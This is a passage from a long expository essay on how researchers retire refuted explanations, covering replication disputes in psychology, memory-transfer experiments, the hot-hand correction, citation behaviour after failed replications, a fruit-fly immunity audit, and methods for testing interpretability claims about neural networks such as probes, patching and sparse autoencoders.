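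This calculation treats the failures as independent. If ten laboratories all use the same faulty procedure, their ten failures provide little more evidence than one would. A preregistered multi-laboratory replication can have this problem because every laboratory follows the same plan.

Mitchell's next premise is that a methods section omits much of what a skilled experimenter knows. His own laboratory asks people in the brain scanner not to sneeze or wiggle a foot, but never mentions this in its papers. A replicator who follows the published method may therefore fail for lack of skill. Earp and Trafimow reply that the original researcher should be able to say which conditions matter. If independent laboratories meet those conditions and still find nothing, the effect at the very least depends on something nobody has identified. They add that a departure from the original method can be an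 improvement. In a well-known experiment, students who had read words associated with old age walked away more slowly. The team that failed to replicate it timed the walkers with laser beams instead of stopwatches, and that change gives little reason to trust its result less.

Mitchell also warns that real effects can look unreliable at first. Research on implicit prejudice, the unconscious evaluation of social groups, gave erratic results until better methods made the effects reliable in the late 1990s. The example is fair, but he chose it knowing how it ended, and many effects that turned out not to exist also gave erratic results at first.

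His last premise is that positive and null results are logically asymmetric. Once someone has seen a black swan, no number of white swans can restore the claim that all swans are white. In the same way, he argues, no number of null results can count against a positive one, so a critic has to show how the positive result came about, for instance by finding an error in the method.

But a positive result in psychology is usually a difference between two averages, and reading it as a real effect also takes auxiliary assumptions, so it is not much like sighting a black swan. Earp and Trafimow conclude that proving a theory is about as problematic as refuting one. They also cite a survey in which 67 per cent of psychologists admitted to selectively reporting studies that had worked. Mitchell, who recommends that researchers specify their designs in advance, concedes that those with enough freedom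 in their analysis can produce any result they like. If so, some published positive results do not reflect real effects.

One of Mitchell's examples illustrates Collins's regress, because he judges a team's competence by its result. Two teams repeated an experiment on how Asian women's mathematics scores change when they think about their Asian identity. Only one found the effect. Mitchell concludes that the other team must have had some problem, because the effect "is known to be reliable".

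Rubin has a different objection to Earp and Trafimow. He reads Lakatos as saying that failed replications should reduce confidence that a programme is progressing, but not confidence in its hard core. Earp and Trafimow, however, were mainly writing about confidence in particular findings. If a finding was the main reason to believe the hard core, losing the finding removes that reason, even if Lakatos's rules allow researchers to keep working on the programme.

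### Memories from other animals

Research on memory transfer is a good test of these arguments because it contains nearly every kind of excuse for a failed test. From the 1950s to the 1970s, several laboratories trained animals, gave tissue from them to untrained animals and reported that the recipients had acquired the memory. *The Golem*, by Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, describes the hope that people might one day learn Shakespeare by swallowing a pill.

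James McConnell began with planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a missing half. He repeatedly shone a light on them and shocked them during its last second, until they reacted to the light alone. When he cut trained worms in two, both halves grew into worms that still reacted to the light. He then fed trained worms to hungry untrained ones. On their first day of training, these cannibals did better than cannibals that had eaten untrained worms.

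*Rip It Up and Start Again* (Colaço, 2018) describes what happened next. Some laboratories could not train planarians at all. Others suspected sensitisation, in which shocks make a worm more reactive in general without teaching it to associate them with light. In 1966 critics fed cannibals worms that had been shocked but not trained, and the cannibals behaved like McConnell's. In another experiment, eating worms whose training the experimenter had deliberately undone had as much effect on the cannibals as eating worms that still remembered it.

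Other researchers turned to rats and mice, which undoubtedly learn.

| Researcher | What the donors learned | Reported result in recipients | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fjerdingstad, 1965 and 1968 | To go to the light, or to the dark | Faster learning of the opposite preference | The effect ran the wrong way |
| Jacobson, 1965 | To approach a food bowl at a click | They approached the bowl without training | 18 experiments in several laboratories failed to repeat it |
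| Ungar, 1972 | To avoid the dark | They avoided the dark | No laboratory could produce the result consistently |

Fjerdingstad's group attributed the reversal to differences between individual rats and to unspecified "inhibitory effects". The group then selected rats that were more exploratory, controlled the temperature of the extracts, and got the reversal again. Something was probably affecting the rats, but it did not behave like a transferred memory. The explanation only accommodated the failure, so it was degenerating by Lakatos's standard.

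Georges Ungar's excuse was better because it could be tested. He thought the memories were in peptides, short chains of the building blocks of proteins. He said the 18 failed experiments were irrelevant to his work because those researchers had not concentrated the peptides, and that Jacobson had succeeded only because his extracts were impure. If Ungar was right, an extract rich in the right peptide should work in any competent laboratory. But a direct repetition of his procedure failed in 1971. In 1972 he reported isolating the peptide in a project with 4,000 trained animals. His paper appeared with a critique by its reviewer, Walter Stewart, who thought its conclusions more likely false than true and challenged Ungar to get other laboratories to repeat the result, which Ungar never managed to do.

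By the end of the 1970s, most researchers agreed that memory transfer did not exist. Collins and Pinch argue that they lacked sufficient reason. They examine three papers that had seemed decisive and find that each covers only part of the evidence. One reported that planarians could not learn, but later work showed that they can. Another reported 18 failures, but these concerned Jacobson's method, not Ungar's. The third, by Stewart, raised objections that applied only to Ungar. In a passage Colaço quotes, Collins and Pinch conclude that memory transfer "was never quite disproved; it just ceased to occupy the scientific imagination".

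Colaço accepts that no single criticism covered all the experiments, but he doesn't think one had to. If a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason, though it doesn't prove that the wall is another colour. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. The critics of memory transfer found one for each major experiment, either a failed replication or a confound (another factor that could have produced the result). Together these left no sound evidence for memory transfer, and no established theory had predicted it.

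Colaço has the better argument about belief. There was even positive evidence of what went wrong in the worm experiments, as Mitchell demands, because shocked tissue alone reproduced the result. The case against the rat experiments is weaker. Frank Rosenblatt's laboratory had repeated Jacobson's result, although the injection seemed to work on only some rats. The failures made those results untrustworthy, but nobody showed what had caused the apparent successes.

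Collins and Pinch are right that this falls short of disproof, and Colaço agrees that it would not be unscientific to look again with new methods. In 2018 David Glanzman's laboratory did something similar when it injected RNA from shocked sea slugs into unshocked ones, which then withdrew for longer when touched. But this was sensitisation, which McConnell's critics had suspected, not a learned association between two events.

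### The hot hand

Researchers can also retire an explanation that was right. Most basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is temporarily more likely to make the next. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this and found no sign of it. Professionals on the Philadelphia 76ers made 51 per cent of their shots after a hit and 54 per cent after a miss. In a controlled experiment, 26 college players each took about 100 shots from places where they scored roughly half the time. Their success rate was only about 3 percentage points higher after three hits in a row than after three misses.

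Everyone agreed that people see streaks in basketball shooting. Players thought shooters really do get hot. Gilovich and his colleagues thought people expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, and so mistake ordinary runs for meaningful ones. Most psychologists accepted this explanation for three decades, and the hot hand became a textbook example of a cognitive illusion.

The mistake was in the null model. The 1985 team assumed that if a 50 per cent shooter has no hot hand, the expected success rate after a run of hits is also 50 per cent. The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed in a 2018 paper that, in a limited number of shots, it is lower. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to see why. There are eight possible sequences, and in six of them at least one of the first two flips is a head, so there is a flip after a head to look at:

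| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shares add up to 2½, and dividing by six gives an average of 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The coin is still fair, and four of the eight flips that follow a head in the table are heads. But averaging by sequence gives the two flips in HHH no more weight than the single flip in HTH. Heads that follow heads tend to bunch together in a few sequences, so the average gives them too little weight.

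A basketball player's record is one such sequence. Pooling every player's shots would avoid this bias but create another, because good shooters take more of the shots that follow runs of hits, which would make it look as if hits cause hits. Miller and Sanjurjo instead calculated the bias for each player. For a 50 per cent shooter with 100 shots and no hot hand, the success rate after three hits should be about 8 percentage points lower than after three misses. The college players' rate had been 3 points higher after three hits. Correcting each player's figures widened this gap to about 13 points, with a standard error of about 5, so the data that had been used to discredit the hot hand were evidence for it.

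Many later studies had confirmed the 1985 result, but those that used the same calculation shared its bias. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, just as failed tests from ten laboratories are not independent if all ten used the same faulty procedure.

Miller and Sanjurjo have found streak shooting in other controlled data, with large differences between players. Real games are harder to interpret, because a player who has been scoring tends to try more difficult shots and attracts closer defenders. Andrew Bocskocsky and two colleagues adjusted for both effects in 2014 and found an improvement of only one or two percentage points.

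It is also unclear whether fans exaggerate. In 1985 they guessed that a 50 per cent shooter would make 61 per cent of shots after a hit and 42 per cent after a miss, a larger gap than the corrected data show even after streaks of three. But a run of hits is a poor indicator of being hot, because lucky runs are common too. Suppose a player makes 70 per cent of shots when hot, which is a fifth of the time, and 45 per cent otherwise, for an average of 50 per cent. If each spell lasts many shots, the chance that the player is hot after three hits in a row is only about 48 per cent. The expected success rate on the next shot is then about 57 per cent, 7 points above average, although the player's success rate when hot is 20 points above average.

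Other experiments suggest that people do misread chance. The correction shows only that this may not be the whole reason they believe in streaks. It also doesn't explain why players get hot, which could be due to confidence, rhythm or something else.

### What each mistake costs

How much evidence a community should require before it retires a mechanism depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let p be the probability that the mechanism is real, K the cost of keeping it if it is false, and D the cost of dropping it if it is true. Dropping it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × K is greater than p × D, which means when

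p < K / (K + D)

Suppose a mechanism is the only reason for giving patients a risky drug, and keeping it by mistake would do nine times as much harm as dropping it by mistake. Doctors should stop relying on the mechanism once its probability falls below 90 per cent. If its probability started at 50 per cent, its defenders would need evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 9 in its favour to keep the drug in use. For a cheap line of research with a large possible benefit, dropping the mechanism by mistake might instead be nine times as bad as keeping it by mistake. A few laboratories would then have reason to continue until the probability fell below 10 per cent, long after most of their colleagues had stopped believing in the mechanism.

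The cost of further research should affect whether people keep studying a mechanism, but not how likely they think it is to be real. Separating these two questions resolves much of the dispute over memory transfer. Researchers could reasonably stop believing in it while one or two laboratories kept looking for it, especially since McConnell's worms were cheap.

Retiring a true explanation does less harm if researchers can easily re-examine the evidence. Miller and Sanjurjo were able to correct the hot-hand study more than thirty years later because the record of the college players' shots still existed.

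## How fast communities let go of a refuted claim

Researchers may keep using an explanation long after evidence has accumulated against it. People who study science itself usually measure this delay by counting citations. If a failed replication changes minds, later papers should cite the original study less often or more critically.

### Four famous effects

In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) studied four psychology effects whose failed replications were hard to overlook. Each effect had failed preregistered tests in 17 to 36 laboratories, with samples 23 to 211 times as large as the originals. The four included ego depletion and facial feedback, the idea that people's facial expressions influence their emotions. The team compared citations of each original paper with citations of everything the same journal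 had published that year, and read 604 citing articles to see whether they treated the effect as real.

Yearly citations of the facial-feedback paper fell from 56 in 2015, the year before the replication, to 41 in 2019, while citations of the comparison articles kept rising. The favourable share of the paper's citations fell from 88 to 78 per cent. Citations of the 1998 radish paper on ego depletion rose from 191 to 199 a year, and the favourable share fell only slightly, from 79 to 77 per cent.

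Most authors who cited these two papers did not mention the replications. In 2019, 18 per cent of those citing the radish paper and 41 per cent of those citing the facial-feedback paper did so. The ego-depletion replication had adapted its computer task from a little-known 2014 study. But more than 88 per cent of the articles that cited that study also cited the replication, presumably because few people outside the debate had heard of either.

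Sixty articles cited both an original study and its replication but still sided with the original, and about half of them explained why. In 45 of the 58 counterarguments found, authors attributed the conflicting results to differences in method or some other moderating condition. They questioned the replicators' competence in only two. The appeal to moderating conditions had some merit for ego depletion, since a longer task later produced a larger effect. But it doesn't excuse authors who cited the original without mentioning any attempt to replicate it.

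### Larger samples

Four case studies can't show what usually happens, but larger studies have examined citations to papers whose findings were retested. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) and *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) both followed papers from the Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat published psychology experiments. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) also covered economics and general science journals. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) looked only at papers that had failed to replicate, and compared each paper's citations before and after the failure.

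| Study | Sample | Comparison | Citations after a failure | Citing papers that mention the replication or its failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schafmeister | 95 replications | Several contrast groups | Little evidence of change | Not reported |
| Von Hippel | 98 papers from 2008 | Papers that replicated | 5% to 9% lower, not distinguishable from zero | Under 3% |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Papers in leading journals | Papers that replicated | Failed papers still cited more, by as much as before | 12% |
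| Clark and colleagues | 228 papers | The same papers before the failure | 14% lower on average | Not measured |

These results conflict less than they seem to. If the margin of error around von Hippel's estimate of a 9 per cent drop includes zero, it also includes a drop of about 18 per cent, so the estimate is compatible with a decline of 14 per cent.

During the 2010s many psychologists came to distrust small experiments in general. This should have reduced citations both of papers that replicated and of papers that did not, so comparing the two groups removes much of the effect. Clark and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the decline they found may reflect the general distrust. But they counted critical citations along with favourable ones, so favourable citations may have fallen by more than 14 per cent.

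Failed replications also vary in visibility. The Reproducibility Project reported each failure as one result among many, so someone looking up the original paper could easily miss it. Clark and colleagues also searched for individual papers reporting failed direct replications. Readers may notice such papers more, but Clark and colleagues did not test whether they have more influence.

Time matters as well. In Clark and colleagues' main model, the gap between actual and expected citations widens every year. Five years after a failure it has reached

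1 − exp(−0.146 − 0.094 × 5) ≈ 0.46

or 46 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent after one year. The 14 per cent average is much lower, apparently because it covers the first 14 years after a paper's publication, and more than 60 per cent of the yearly counts came from before the failure. The five-year figure is fragile, though. Other versions of the model put it anywhere from 19 to 57 per cent. Connor's explanation for the gradual decline, in Times Higher Education's *Papers that fail to replicate ‘less likely to be cited’*, is that news of a failed replication spreads slowly and researchers act on it slowly.

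A larger analysis now under way uses the FORRT Library of Replication Attempts, a database of more than 1,000 replications from several fields. In 2026 Josefina Weinerova of Birkbeck, University of London, presented preliminary results comparing papers with a failed replication to matched control papers. The analysis also examines whether the effect of a failed replication depends on the journal's rank or on free access to the paper. Her conference abstract gives no figures.

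### What citations leave out

Authors cite papers for their methods, as history or out of habit. Hardwicke and colleagues partly addressed this problem by reading the citing passages, but they classified each by its attitude to the effect, not the mechanism. A passage that cites the radish experiment as evidence of ego depletion but attributes the result to ordinary fatigue would count as favourable, even though its author has dropped the original explanation. Authors can also name a mechanism they don't believe in, as some do with internal covariate shift.

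Researchers can also drop an explanation without writing anything about it. *Psychology, replication & beyond*, a 2016 commentary, suggests that hypotheses in psychology mostly disappear because researchers lose interest. Readers outside the field may then find a claim in the literature without knowing that specialists have abandoned it.

### Cold cases in fruit-fly immunity

An audit of research on the fruit fly's immune system found many claims that may have been in this position. According to EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*, the immunologist Bruno Lemaitre and his team worked with other groups for six years to review 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011. They extracted 1,006 major claims and looked for later studies that had tested them.

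About 61 per cent of the claims were verified. Published papers had contradicted only 31, and nobody had tested another 285. Several laboratories then tested 45 of these experimentally, and 38 failed, more than doubling the number of contradicted claims.

The team did not choose the 45 claims at random. It chose 31 because other research made them look suspicious, and all 31 failed. It chose the other 14 because they were easy to test, and half of those failed. Fourteen claims are too few for a reliable estimate of how many of the remaining 240 are wrong. But the failure of all 31 suspicious claims suggests that specialists could already tell which claims were bad. Nobody had published the evidence, so a newcomer to the field could have built a project on any of them.

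*Statistics on methods associated with challenged claims*, a table from the audit, lists likely reasons for the errors. Some researchers had not ruled out other explanations. Others had disabled a gene and found that the flies' immune response changed, but the change was caused by immune tissues that had developed abnormally. Removal tests of a proposed cause have the same problem with side effects.

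Audits can also be wrong. *Reproducibility of Scientific Claims in Drosophila Immunity* (Westlake and colleagues, 2025) describes the individual retests, and a reviewer of the paper objected to one involving a receptor on immune cells. The original paper had claimed that the cells need the receptor to bind bacteria properly, but the auditors tested whether they need it to engulf bacteria. More generally, the retests used different methods from the originals, so a failed retest may mean only that a claim holds under narrower conditions than its authors thought.

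### Authors who lose confidence

Authors often know about problems in their studies that no outsider can see. But the original authors published the contradiction for only about five of the 69 fruit-fly claims that were eventually contradicted.

*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collected 13 statements from psychologists describing findings they had published but no longer believed because of their own mistakes. Julia Strand, for example, had reported that watching a pulsing circle made it less effortful to understand speech in noise. When she tried to extend the work, she discovered that the effect was an artefact of her program, which had accidentally delayed the timer whenever the circle was absent.

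Thomas Zentall's pigeons could choose an option that always led to food, or one that led half the time to a signal that food was coming and otherwise to a signal that it was not. They chose both about equally often. Zentall and a colleague concluded that the birds cared only about how reliable the "food" signal was, and it was perfectly reliable in both cases. After longer training, however, pigeons preferred the option that fed them half as often. Zentall now thinks that pigeons also respond to the contrast between what they expect and what they get. A bird that expects food half the time is pleasantly surprised by a signal that guarantees it.

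Researchers rarely state publicly that they have lost confidence in their own findings, but such doubts are common. Rohrer and colleagues surveyed 316 researchers anonymously, and 44 per cent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Another 14 per cent were not sure whether their experience counted, in some cases because they had stopped believing their explanation but still believed in the effect, or the reverse. The survey asked those who had definitely lost confidence about one case each, and only 17 per cent of these cases were on the public record. Of those who had not gone public, 68 per cent felt too unsure to do so, 46 per cent thought the finding had attracted too little attention to make it worthwhile, and 33 per cent worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. The team recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, which may have attracted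 unusually self-critical people, so the percentages may not hold for researchers in general.

### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while active in research. The team used the keywords, titles and abstracts of articles to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. It then compared publication in these subfields before and after a scientist's death with publication in 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

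After a leading scientist died, their former co-authors published less in the subfield, and outsiders, who had not co-authored with the scientist, published more. In a working-paper version of their study, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that outsiders' output rose by 8.6 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. In the raw averages, activity was declining in both groups of subfields, but outsiders' output declined more slowly where a leading scientist had died. The outsiders' papers drew on different literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

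The team found little sign that the leading scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. Fewer newcomers arrived in fields where the dead scientist's close collaborators could still limit access to funding or publication.

This is good evidence that prominent people influence who works on a subject, but only indirect evidence about how communities abandon explanations. The team measured publications and funding, not beliefs, and newcomers can take up new questions without rejecting anything their predecessor claimed. Planck's remark also has little support if taken literally. Azoulay and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices do.

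### What might speed up retirement

The most direct evidence concerns concessions by the original authors. In an experiment by Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, 96 Americans imagined reading about a remarkable finding and then about a report that contradicted it. They rated how likely the original finding was to be correct:

| | Original authors silent | Original authors concede |
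|---|---|---|
| Report in a low-ranked online journal | 79% | 42% |
| Report in the same prestigious journal as the original | 50% | 16% |

The participants were not specialists and had no data to judge. They also rated the versions without a concession first, so they could easily guess the purpose of the added sentence. A later experiment did not test concessions, but it avoided some of these problems by showing each of 73 people with at least a master's degree in social science a real finding and one version of the journal information. Belief fell by 21 percentage points if the contradiction had appeared in the same journal and by 9 if in a lower-ranked one.

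A claim can persist in the literature after its proponent abandons it. Wise gave up his view of dopamine and pleasure in 1997, but a version of it still appeared in a 2023 review.

Making contradictions easier to find is a plausible remedy, given how few citing papers mention them. Von Hippel recommends that journals require authors to cite replications alongside the original findings, and that search engines and databases rank replications higher. He shows that such measures are needed but does not test whether they would work.

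There is even weaker evidence that researchers drop a claim faster when a better explanation is available. A better explanation gives them something else to use, as the contrast mechanism did for Zentall, but many researchers gave up the idea of a magnetic sensor in the pigeon's beak without a replacement, and the pleasure account of dopamine has survived for decades alongside a well-known rival. None of the citation studies compared claims that had a replacement with claims that did not. Researchers could use the FORRT database to make this comparison if someone recorded whether a rival explanation was available at the time of each failed replication.

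## How explanations of a neural network's internals are tested

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can repeat an experiment on it exactly, which should make a false claim about a network easier to retire than one about fruit flies or pigeons. But a network has so many activations that someone looking for a pattern will usually find one, and networks often compute the same thing in more than one way. Much of the argument in mechanistic interpretability is therefore about which tests to trust.

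*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that change something inside it. Probes and sparse autoencoders are used mainly to observe, while ablation and patching are used to intervene.

### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents the sentiment of film reviews, a researcher runs a thousand labelled reviews through it, records the activations a₁, a₂ and so on, and fits the weights in

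score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

If a positive score reliably picks out favourable reviews that played no part in the fitting, the activations contain information about sentiment.

A probe may find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use, because networks pass on much of their input whether or not they need it. In the chain X → M → Y, from input to activations to output, a probe shows that M varies with X but doesn't test whether M affects Y. Researchers can test this by erasing the information from the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

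### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the properties that researchers look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to discover a network's features without labels. A feature is an interpretable property that the network represents, such as "this text is about law". Many units respond to several unrelated things, so examining single units is not a reliable way to identify features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own pattern across many units. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other if few features are active at once.

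A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates the list of activations x as a weighted sum of directions d:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training reduces the error of this approximation. In the basic design, it also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths z, which pushes most of them to zero. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) split the 2,304 activations in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B language model into 73,728 directions, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

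Researchers then label a direction by reading the texts that activate it most, or ask another language model to do so. Even if the directions rebuild the activations with little error, the network may not compute with them, since other sets of directions might rebuild the activations equally well.

### A small patching example

Ablation tests a component by removing its contribution, typically by setting an activation to zero, and observing the output. But the activation may never normally be zero, so the network can fail simply because the value is abnormal, as a neuron can under extreme stimulation. Patching reduces this problem by replacing the activation with its value from a run on another input.

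A common test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the language model GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The network gives each possible next word a score called a logit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mary's logit minus John's is 3, which makes Mary e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as John. In a corrupted version of the sentence, Mary gives the drink and the difference is −3.

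The researcher runs the corrupted sentence again but overwrites the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, with its value from the original sentence. The difference rises to 1.5. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the standard measure as:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75

Copying this one activation restores three quarters of the difference, so the attention head can influence the answer. Whether it normally does is less certain, especially when researchers patch several activations together.

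Patching can make a wrong explanation look right, as a network with three units shows. Units A and C copy the input, and unit B always outputs 0. The network's output is 2B + C, which equals C because B is 0. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network uses the sum of A and B to represent the input. The sum always equals the input, so a probe could read the input from it perfectly. To patch the sum from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1, the researcher raises A and B by 1 each, to 2 and 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. Recovery is 100 per cent, although A is connected to nothing and B is normally 0. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that patching combinations of activations in language models can produce this illusion.

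### Saliency maps of untrained networks

A network with random weights makes a good null model because it has the same architecture as a trained one but has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used such networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers, and compared the maps produced along the way with the original map.

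The simplest map shows how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This map changed as the team randomized the network's weights, as it should if it reflects what the network learned. Guided Backprop, a popular variant that discards negative values while tracing the score back to the pixels, produced nearly the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using the classifier.

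The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing from the shuffled labels about what distinguishes one digit from another.

Looking at the maps was not always enough to tell how much they had changed. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised several blocks. But when the team compared the positive and negative values in the maps, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

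The control itself assumes that a good map of a trained network should look different from a map of a random one. But if an image contains a single object, both maps may show that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this test, because it highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and produced a visibly different map for a random one. The 2018 result shows only that Guided Backprop's maps can sometimes be uninformative about the network.

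### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If 10,000 tests each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 10 false alarms are expected. Bennett's team left out the correction for the number of tests to show what happens without it.

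*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the comparison to neural networks. The researchers gave 300 film reviews to a version of BERT (an older Google language model) with random weights. Some patterns of activation correlated with the reviewers' sentiment at the usual threshold of significance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, as it does for the salmon.

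However, a probe also predicted sentiment from the random network better than guessing would, and this needs a different explanation from the salmon result. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, but a random network receives the words of the review and passes on a scrambled version of them. A probe can recover part of the sentiment from that version, even though training did not put the information there.

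The team therefore compared trained networks with 100 randomised copies instead of with guessing. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies it can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with 100 randomised copies |
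|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better, most of all in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better, by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Every layer is better | The final layers are better |

For place names, a probe could already account for about 45 per cent of the variation in location using only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the figure was still 38 per cent. The trained network's final layers did better than the random ones by a statistically clear margin, so training had added something, but far less than comparing the trained network with guessing suggests.

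The sentiment result is not evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies tended to grow in later layers. Reviews also contain words such as "awful" that directly indicate the sentiment, so a trained network has little room to improve on a random one.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*Dead Salmons* separates four problems that researchers often group together as unreliability. The examples in the table come from cases in this section.

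| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the sample or the random starting weights | Uncorrected correlations in a random network | More data, repeated runs, corrections for many tests |
| Poor fit | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind matches the network badly | A sparse autoencoder that leaves much of the activations unexplained | Reporting the remaining error, allowing other kinds of explanation |
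| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits that reproduce the same output | Tests on which the explanations disagree |
| A measure that does not match the claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | Taking a successful probe as proof that the network computes something | Randomised networks, or a narrower claim |

More data helps only with the first problem. A researcher with unlimited data could measure the probe's accuracy on a random network perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

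### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In 2023 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and a study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported features in small language models that people could understand, such as one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. By 2024 Anthropic had applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4. Encouraged by these early results, many researchers hoped for a dictionary of each network's own concepts that they could use to monitor and edit what the network was doing.

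If sparse autoencoders find the units a network uses, tools built on them should do at least as well as simpler ones. Several teams tested this in 2025. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, including tasks with few examples or wrong labels. The feature probes sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tried to steer what language models wrote about. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than every method of changing activations, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

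Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting harmful requests. An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on types of request missing from its training data. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar types but distinctly worse on new ones. This casts particular doubt on the original hope that the features are the network's real concepts, because real concepts should carry over to new examples better than arbitrary combinations of activations. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

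Defenders of sparse autoencoders answered that some of the comparisons had used the method badly or for the wrong purpose. Dana Arad and colleagues found that many features respond to a concept in the input but have little influence on the output. Steering only with features that did influence the output improved the results two- to threefold and made them competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders are poor at acting on concepts people already know but good at finding ones nobody had thought of. An ordinary probe can't find such concepts because somebody has to label its examples.

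The second reply is reasonable, but it supports a more modest claim, that a tool for suggesting hypotheses can be useful even if its features are not the network's own units, as long as someone tests those hypotheses in other ways.

#### Random networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores given to explanations are good evidence of interpretability. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the same models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. If the explanations describe something the network has learned, they should score much lower for random networks.

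In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, the team gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, which removed the consistent link between words and activations. The scores then fell almost to the level of guessing, which showed that the test could detect a lack of structure, though it could not distinguish structure the model had learned from structure already in the text.

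The features differed, however. In random networks, a feature typically responded to only one or a few words, which makes such features easy to explain. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues stress that their result does not show that autoencoders miss what a network has learned. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in small models, and earlier work on chess-playing networks had found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

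Korznikov and colleagues used a different control, in which the language model was fully trained but part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the directions, another largely fixed which inputs activate each feature, and a third let the directions move a little. The table compares these partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
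|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
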